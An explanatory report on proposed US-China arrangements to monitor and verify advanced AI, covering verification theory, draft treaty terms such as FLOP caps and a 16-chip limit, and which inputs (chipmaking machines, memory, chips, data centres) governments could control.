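# A US-China regime to monitor and verify advanced AI, and which inputs it should control

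## What is being proposed, and what must a reader know first?

Under a proposed US-China regime to monitor and verify advanced AI, the two countries, and in some versions their largest technology firms, would accept limits on dangerous AI systems and let each other check that the limits are kept. Most versions focus on the specialised chips that AI runs on and the buildings that house them. Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, proposed an early and prominent version in *The AI power paradox* (2023), published in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

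As of December 2026, the US and China have a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and have agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. They announced both in September, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They have not agreed to any limits on AI, and neither has a right to inspect the other's chips, data centres or models.

### The 2023 proposal

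Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI needs at least three overlapping regimes, each of which borrows from an existing institution:

- A global scientific body, on the pattern of the UN's climate panel, would assess what AI can do and advise governments.
- An arrangement between the United States and China, on the pattern of arms control, would restrain their race and slow the spread of dangerous systems.
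- A "Geotechnology Stability Board", on the pattern of the Financial Stability Board that watches over world finance, would respond to crises, for instance by ordering a dangerous model off the internet.

The essay spends only about two paragraphs on the US-China arrangement. It says Washington and Beijing should look for common ground and even for guardrails "proposed and policed by a third party". The monitoring and verification methods of arms control might then be applied to the most important of the inputs needed to build or run advanced AI, and the essay names advanced semiconductors and data centres. *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a one-page version from Bremmer's firm, Eurasia Group, is more definite about who takes part. It says the US, China "and their largest technology companies" should set up the regime together.

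The proposal is meant to address two dangers, an arms race between the two governments and the spread of very harmful AI systems to criminals, terrorists or a rogue state. According to the essay, each government fears the other's lead more than it fears the technology, so each speeds up, and a pause looks like "foolish unilateral disarmament". Both governments have an interest in preventing spread, since neither gains when a criminal group acquires something that threatens both, and the essay identifies this as an area where cooperation may be worthwhile. Ending a race requires much more of them, because each has to give up something it wants.

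Why have companies sign? Bremmer and Suleyman's reason is practical. Outside China, a handful of firms own the computing power and the algorithms, and they alone understand most of what they are building. A treaty that bound only governments would miss the people who make the decisions. In a follow-up article, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, concede that putting companies into high diplomacy may be close to unprecedented, but think that leaving them out would doom any scheme from the start. States would keep the final veto. The argument fits American firms better than Chinese ones, though, because the essay itself describes China as having woven its technology companies into the state. (Suleyman also had a stake in the question, as the head of a company that might have had a seat at the table.)

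The essay does not specify which systems the two countries would limit, at what level, or who the third party would be. It also acknowledges that governments that control chips can do little to stop a model from spreading once someone has trained it, which is a serious weakness. Later proposals are more specific and much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, so that nobody builds superintelligence before it is safe. People would keep access to current, safe AI applications.

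### Chips, compute and models

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a model, the developer starts with roughly random weights, runs large amounts of text or other data through the model, and uses a program to adjust the weights slightly after each batch to reduce errors. A shorter round of further training, called fine-tuning, shapes the model's behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference.

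All of this is arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 per second at the precision developers often use for training. Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. "Compute" means both computing power and the hardware that supplies it.

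Suppose a treaty sets a compute threshold that forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and that H100 chips in practice reach about 40% of their top speed. A developer with 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. With 10,000 it would take nine or ten months, and with 100 it would take about 79 years. In practice, then, a limit on the amount of arithmetic mainly restricts the use of large collections of expensive chips that draw a lot of electricity.

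AI chips sit in data centres, which supply power and cooling and link them through fast networks so that thousands can work on one model. In 2025 the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, according to an Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The study also warns against treating a single data centre as the unit of control, because developers can spread one training run over several.

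The compute behind the most powerful AI models is growing fast, but sources disagree about how fast. The 2023 essay gives a tenfold increase every year for a decade, while the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives a doubling roughly every six months, or fourfold a year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies compute by ten billion and the second by about one million. At either rate, a threshold that covers only the largest models when negotiators write it will cover many more a few years later, unless somebody keeps revising it.

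Weights are a file that can be copied, whereas a chip can be in only one place and making another takes a very specialised factory. *The AI power paradox* recounts that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked to the internet within days of its debut in March 2023. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, then run it and fine-tune it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall it. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did, although serving millions of users still takes large data centres. This is the reason for the essay's concession about spread. Rules on chips mostly affect the making of new models and their use at scale, and hardly affect small-scale use of a model that is already out.

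### Checking a rival

In arms control, as Ifft explains in *Witness for the Prosecution*, monitoring means gathering data that bear on an obligation, while verification is the judgement officials make at the political level about whether a party is keeping it. For example, metering a data centre's power use is monitoring, but concluding that its owner has trained a forbidden model is verification. That conclusion may rest on intelligence that inspectors never see. Ifft notes that this is why inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation".

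Verification has two roles. The Prover is the state that tries to show it has complied, and the Verifier is the state or institution that tests the claim. In a US-China deal, each country would play both. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes the difficult case in which a state wants to demonstrate its compliance but also looks for ways around the checks.

Inspectors can check what a country has reported much more easily than they can check that it has left nothing out. If China reports a data centre with 50,000 AI chips, American inspectors can go and count them, but no visit can show that China has no unreported data centres. This is the reason for distinguishing declared compute, which a party has reported, from undeclared compute, which it has not. Knowing how many chips a country owns in total limits how many it could be using in secret. If a country is known to own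 a million chips and inspectors can account for 950,000, at most 50,000 are in secret use. This reasoning fails if the country also makes chips in secret.

Verification is not expected to provide certainty. The United States has in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report. Timing is the important part of this standard for AI, because some violations leave much less time to respond than others. The other side would have some weeks or months to notice and react to a forbidden training run that lasts four months, but almost no time to react to the theft of a copy of the weights.

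### Why a state hesitates to go first

Even a state that would gladly limit its AI if its rival did the same does worst if it holds back alone while the rival carries on in secret. If it cannot tell whether the rival is holding back, racing is the cautious choice, even though both countries end up worse off than if both had held back. Verification is supposed to let each country check what the other is doing. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, think this could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026), though finding arrangements that both accept will take more research and testing.

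How good does the checking have to be? The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a model in which one state might arm secretly and the other watches from outside. With the notation slightly shortened, a deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side measures the temptation to cheat. G is what the cheat gains by arming successfully, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses; λ is the chance that one round of effort succeeds; and k is the cost of the effort. The left-hand side measures what cheating puts at risk. S is the value the two states save by not racing or fighting, so it is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses that reward if the effort succeeds, because everyone then sees the result. If the effort fails, the watcher still spots it with probability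 τ, and the cheat loses the reward in that case too. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts future payoffs.

In an example with invented numbers, λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1, G is 50, and discounting is ignored. The temptation is then 4 and the expected penalty is 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds if the watcher catches at least one failed attempt in three. If G doubles to 100, the temptation rises to 9 and the watcher has to catch about eight in nine. The more decisive each government believes AI to be, the better the checks must be before it will sign. Bremmer and Suleyman report that both governments believe AI will give the winner a decisive strategic edge.

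The formula does not include trust. In February 2026, Bremmer described the US-China AI relationship as one of "literally zero trust", in GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer*. That would rule out a deal that depends on good faith, but not necessarily one that depends on detecting violations.

### The price of openness

The obvious way to raise τ is to admit the other side's inspectors, but inspectors who come to confirm one fact will learn others. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned weapons also sees how the base is laid out and defended. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. A deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side could exploit what it learns in a conflict. Where the trade-off is severe, no level of access meets both conditions, and the two states go on arming even if both would prefer the deal.

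The talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s ran into this problem. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but its policymakers then concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty relied on narrower access. American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

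A state can sometimes check that others are obeying a treaty without their help. Limits on battleships between the world wars needed no inspectors, because such ships took years to build and were hard to hide. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about a country's investment in AI chips and power supply, but *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that they cannot reliably learn what the chips are calculating. One data centre may be training a forbidden model while another of the same size answers customers' questions. Checking a rule about training therefore requires the cooperation of whoever runs the machines.

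That cooperation can expose valuable information to inspectors. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and the training code reveals methods that would be very valuable to rivals, which worries the companies as much as it does their governments. Even a list of addresses can be sensitive if armed forces depend on the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the trade-off sharpest where basic facts such as location or computing capacity reveal other strategic information.

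A third party of the kind Bremmer and Suleyman have in mind could ease this by seeing everything and reporting only whether each side has complied. Both governments would then have to trust the third party, so detection would not fully replace trust, as it was meant to. The alternative is to narrow what a check reveals, as the missile sensor did. A check that revealed only whether the host had complied would not weaken the host's security.

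## What could the two countries promise each other, and can each promise be checked?

What needs checking depends on what the parties have promised, and negotiators sometimes choose promises that they know can be checked. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries had trouble detecting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the treaty as a precedent for an AI agreement that would start with the largest data centres, which are the easiest to find.

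The United States and China could make promises ranging from warning each other after an accident to halting the development of more capable AI. A more demanding promise can be easier to check. For example, inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off far more easily than they can confirm that it is doing only permitted work.

### From goals to claims

An inspector cannot test a goal such as "develop AI responsibly". Shih and colleagues examine how governments could turn such goals into concrete claims that another party can check. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Judging by the names, the evidence would come partly from people who examine a developer's work, partly from mathematical proof, and partly from chips and data centres. They note that the mechanisms vary in maturity, so a claim that is easy to write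 into a treaty may not yet have a reliable check.

The hardware engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives three examples of checkable claims:

- A set of chips is running inference and no training.
- The model running on those chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests.
- A training run is following agreed code and using agreed data.

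A data centre could satisfy one of these claims and violate another. If it served a dangerous, untested model to an army, the claim about inference would still be true. Negotiators therefore have to decide which danger worries them before they choose a claim.

### Promises to warn, test and report

The least demanding promise is to warn the other side when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. In September, Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported a proposal for such warnings about incidents that threaten national security. A few days later, the two presidents agreed to open a channel. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, understood that the channel was already running, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026).

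The two countries can promise to warn each other of AI incidents with almost no verification, because a government gains little by breaking that promise. To check it, a verifier would have to establish that each reported incident happened as described and, much harder, that the other side has not hidden any. If a model misbehaves inside a Chinese company and nobody outside notices, American officials have no way of knowing that a warning was due.

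The two countries would still need to agree on what counts as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet linked to Chinese state television, observes in *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) that Chinese has a single word for both "safety" and "security", which English speakers in the field treat as very different things. It also observes that American participants in unofficial talks tend to worry about a catastrophe for humanity, while Chinese participants tend to worry about specific harms from AI in use. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes standing groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, with a joint consultation and review after each incident. Such a review would give each side some chance to test the other's account.

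A promise to test models before release is more demanding. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua University scholar Dong wants rigorous tests of a model's most troubling capabilities, such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. Dong favours tests that a third party runs and others can repeat. A rival government would need to know that the tests took place, gave the reported results and were good enough to expose the danger, and that the model now in service is the one that passed.

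A government testing the other country's model will want to keep some of its tests secret, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to pass. But the country that owns the model will want proof that the secret tests are not a way to spy on it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford study, recommends open research on how to supply that proof, while accepting that the proof may never be perfect.

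The word "release" also leaves a gap, since a company or an army can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a technical design, lists sample rules that the two countries might agree on. One rule requires approval before any deployment, including inside the company that made the model.

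A promise to report large training runs would build on existing domestic measures. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the EU, the United States and China have all introduced measures under which AI developers report on their own systems, but self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Each country would have to check that the other's reports are accurate, meaning that each run used the stated code, data and amount of computing. It would also have to check that no large run went unreported, which again raises the problem of undeclared compute. The treaty would also need rules for adding up the stages of training, or a developer could split one large run into several that each stay below the reporting threshold.

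Some proposals attach conditions to the report. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends setting a compute threshold and requiring rigorous oversight of development above it, with audits of the models and of the developer's security and governance.

### Promises about training and inference

A promise to use certain chips only for inference would let both countries keep selling AI services while they slow the development of new models. The verifier would have to confirm that those chips are never used for training. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that connecting a data centre's chips with slow cables could effectively limit it to inference.

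The boundary between training and inference is blurry. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model produces large numbers of answers, and a program then adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, so "inference-only" chips could do that part of the work for a training run elsewhere.

Inference can also be dangerous in itself. A model that is good at AI research could help design its successor on chips that never train anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that checking for this would be much harder than checking whether somebody is making a new model, but thought the models of the time did not obviously pose the problem. That assumption has quickly become harder to defend. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according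 to IFP, a Washington think tank. A promise to use chips only for inference now offers less protection than it would have in 2025.

Partly for such reasons, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* rejects checks that measure only total training FLOP or the split between training and inference. Its design would instead capture evidence of every job the chips run. The hardest case it aims to catch is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, on the reasoning that a system able to catch this could also catch secret training. This standard is very demanding, and meeting it would bring the inspectors' equipment much closer to customers' data.

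Checking a cap on training requires less detail about each job, but the cap has to hold across the whole country. The verifier would need to know roughly how much training the declared chips have done, and to know that no large group of undeclared chips exists.

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, argues for capping the computation used to train a model, even though what people fear is its abilities. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. MIRI concedes that compute tracks ability only roughly, because better data and algorithms can produce a more capable model with less computation.

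For a halt to last, the two countries would also have to promise to stop some research, because a fixed cap allows stronger models every year if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The verifier would then have to find out what thousands of people are working on, and research leaves no physical trace comparable to a data centre.

### What is verifiable today, and after five years of work

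The Oxford study sorts possible agreements into five families and gives approximate ratings for an example or two from each.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
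| Pool resources | Joint work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" in the table mean that the country handing over knowledge or chips has to accept the risk that the other will misuse them.

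Most of the promises discussed so far (testing, reporting, inference-only use and caps on training) are rules about what data centres compute. According to the study, such rules can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. An incident warning is closer to sharing knowledge, which may help explain why the two governments were able to start there. A joint AI project would tie the two countries together more closely than a cap would, but it counts as verifiable now because international institutions usually give their members enough information to check that nobody is misusing the common resources.

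*Verification for International AI Governance* bases these ratings on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute yields much more capable AI. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to govern that work in detail. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

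The assumptions make the technical and political problem harder, but the "yes" in the last column still depends on governments making the effort and on somebody developing and installing the equipment. That equipment includes special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a neutral data centre that both sides have checked. The five years are counted from the start of that work. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to begin preparing verification measures and to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. Neither step would commit either country to a limit.

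### A draft treaty for a halt

Scher and colleagues have written out the heavy end of the range as a full draft treaty. The halt on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, could last for decades. The draft sorts training by size:

- It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to report the code, the data and the expected FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
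- A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.
- Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect stay in use, but nobody may train them further by more than 10^23 FLOP.

The draft sets a separate limit for existing models because the most that governments could hope to stop is large modifications to them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. The draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, and it counts FLOP so that developers can't lower the total by switching number formats. It also allows exceptions, with oversight, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

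These limits are very low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26, a hundred times the draft's cap.

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. The director-general could change a FLOP threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

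Because both inspectors must approve medium-sized runs, either government could block a run by a company from the other country without showing that anyone had broken a rule.

The draft needs its research bans, though they are probably the hardest of its promises to verify. They cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development, so they think tracking a good share of the most important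 people may be feasible. They acknowledge that a few people exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but according to the Oxford study, rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today. The disagreement is mainly about how much intrusion states would tolerate. The draft agreement would keep inspectors in data centres continuously and require owners to turn off any chips whose activity the inspectors could not determine. The Oxford study looks for checks that even secretive military users could accept. If both governments would accept foreign inspectors and idle chips, much of the five-year wait would be unnecessary. Scher and colleagues see no political will for the full agreement at present, and they propose reaching it in stages,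 beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

### The 16-chip limit

To keep training under the cap, the draft requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to sit in a declared and monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The limit makes sense only alongside the cap. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second and spends half of that on useful work. Sixteen of them then deliver

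16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years. Many developers now train with shorter, 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100 and would cut the run to about two years.

| Size of run | 16 H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each | 16 H100s with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | About two weeks | About one week |
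| 10^24 FLOP (the cap) | About 4 years | About 2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (roughly the largest runs of 2025) | About 1,980 years | About 1,000 years |

An unmonitored site could therefore carry out a run that should have had approval, but it would need years to exceed the cap. MIRI, which uses the faster figure, notes that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might detect it.

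A cheat could use many small sites at once. If the slow connections between them didn't delay training, a hundred sites would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. The draft forbids linking sites this way, but each one would look legal to an inspector who found it alone. In April 2026 MIRI tightened the definition, so a group of chips is now also too large if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the cheat to use five times as many sites.

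The obvious objection is that a limit of 16 chips is far too low. Training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP have already taken place without a catastrophe, so a limit that makes such a run take 1,980 years seems to guard against nothing. A critic might accept a limit that makes it take 50 years. Even if better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, the run would still take about 50 years on 64 H100s, and a limit set there would interfere with fewer universities and small firms.

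MIRI answers that the limit is meant to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller than the run in the objection. A single unmonitored site with 64 chips could reach that cap in about a year, or in six months with 8-bit numbers. Anyone who accepts the cap has a good reason to want a limit near 16 chips, so the dispute is about the cap.

MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computing it takes to build a dangerous system, and that the amount needed for any given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. The treaty might take a year or two to come into force, and by then training at the cap would produce a more capable model than it does today. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. This is a fair reason to set a low cap, but not a reason to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25, and MIRI says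 it is not tied to the number. MIRI also acknowledges that setting the cap too low would forgo a great deal of benefit.

Higher limits are easier to verify. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. Raising the limit to 64 would barely help, since 64 chips are also easy to hide. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would help much more, because a run of that size might occupy 100,000 chips. But it would leave a far smaller safety margin if dangerous abilities need less computing than people expect.

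## Which inputs could be controlled, and how do they compare?

A control point is an input to AI, or a stage in that input's supply chain, where governments can apply a rule and check that people follow it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make an input easier to govern. Put as questions, they give four tests of a control point:

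- Can it be seen? Records, inspectors or satellites have to be able to show that the input is there.
- Can it be withheld? Somebody has to be able to refuse it to a user who breaks the rules.
- Can it be counted? A limit needs a unit, and both sides have to get the same total.
- Do few suppliers make it? A rule that binds three companies is much easier to run than one that binds three thousand.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four, and rate data, algorithms and skilled people high on none. They acknowledge a bias because they looked only at deep learning. This family of methods, which is behind today's large models, uses far more computing than some older kinds of AI.

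Compute depends on a supply chain of separate products, some of which pass the tests better than others. The chain starts with machines that print circuits, continues through factories that make processors and memory, and ends in data centres, where a customer on another continent may rent computing power.

### Chipmaking machines

Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. Finer patterns fit more transistors onto a chip, so it can do more arithmetic. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars, according to Sastry and colleagues. The machines are large, expensive and few, so they are easy to count, and it is easy for ASML or the Dutch government to block a sale.

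The United States has used this control point for years. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar who testified to a House committee in April, traces the ban on selling EUV machines to China to the first Trump administration. US rules added other advanced chipmaking tools in October 2022 and October 2023. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of those tools, introduced their own export licensing in 2023.

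Chinese factories have to rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. They expose the same layer several times to get a finer pattern, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each working one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about half the density of the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

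The ban may not hold indefinitely. Chan reports that a Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away, and that Chinese factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines before 2030. A rule on machines also works slowly because it affects only future chips, and it provides no information about what a chip is computing.

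### Memory and packaging

A finished AI chip combines several pieces of silicon. A logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold data such as the model's weights and feed that data to the logic die quickly. Advanced packaging joins the pieces on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM outside China. Nvidia takes about half of the world's supply (Epoch AI assumes 52% for 2026 in its model). TSMC makes the logic dies and does much of the packaging.

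The US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. The analysts whose figures Epoch AI uses expect CXMT to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028.

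Chan identifies the capacity to make advanced logic dies as the main near-term bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production, while Epoch AI identifies memory. The disagreement matters for controlling Chinese output from outside, because restricting a part that is not scarce achieves little. The two views may be closer than they look, because Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which comes partly from SMIC's older process, to become a bigger constraint.

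Huawei has also worked around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by using slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. Half of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 use this slower memory, but they suit only some of the work of running a model. Withholding HBM has therefore reduced the number and quality of Huawei's chips but has not stopped production.

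Memory and packaging may be more useful for checking a count of chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts numbers of chips into the memory, packaging and wafers they use. Inspectors could do the calculation in reverse. If a country's factories had taken in enough HBM for a million chips but the country had declared only 700,000, it would have to explain the difference.

### Finished chips and the rules on them

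Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading designs. A rule that covered only Nvidia's chips would miss much of the world's AI compute. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to produce in the whole year.

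Chips are easy to count, and their speed and memory are published. They are harder to detect than the machines that make them, because a crate of chips looks like a crate of any other electronics. Smugglers have moved large numbers of them.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 it relaxed the rules for the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Officials now consider applications one by one instead of presuming refusal, and a 25% tariff applies to eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The total covers H200s and a comparable AMD chip. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed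 as an H100, so the licences covered roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

Most of those chips have not reached mainland China, largely because Beijing has restricted imports. By August, the Chinese government was issuing import licences case by case and requiring companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In early November, about 600,000 H200s were awaiting approval in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, but did not say why or for how long (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

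Beijing's motive is to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies want the chips. China also has a control of its own further up the supply chain, because it dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets and in parts of chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October it announced much wider rules that reached advanced chipmaking, but it suspended the wider rules a month later as part of a trade truce.

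### How much compute each country has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records. Using an older measure based on known clusters of chips, Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15% in May 2025.

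The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, China's total would be around 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The share would be roughly 9% at the low end of the smuggling range and 17% at the high end.

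A country's share of chips also depends on whether they are counted by location or by user. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds nothing to China's total by location, but it may train its best model on those chips.

China's own chip production is small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is under 4% of Nvidia's total, or at most 6% within the error ranges. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei and concludes that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output.

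Huawei accounts for only part of Chinese production. Chan cites market data in which Chinese designers had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, with Huawei making about half of those sales. Another designer, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. But a count in H100-equivalents probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because their software is immature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it had to go back to Nvidia even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

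### Data centres, electricity and rented computing

A large data centre is easy to see. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a cost of $6.4 billion. It bases these figures on satellite images, the cooling equipment, company statements and knowledge of the chips, none of which required access to the site.

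Sites of this size are also few. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts worldwide in 2023, though the number has certainly grown since. Ownership is concentrated too, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But building a data centre takes no secret skill, so a government that wanted to prevent one would do better to withhold the chips.

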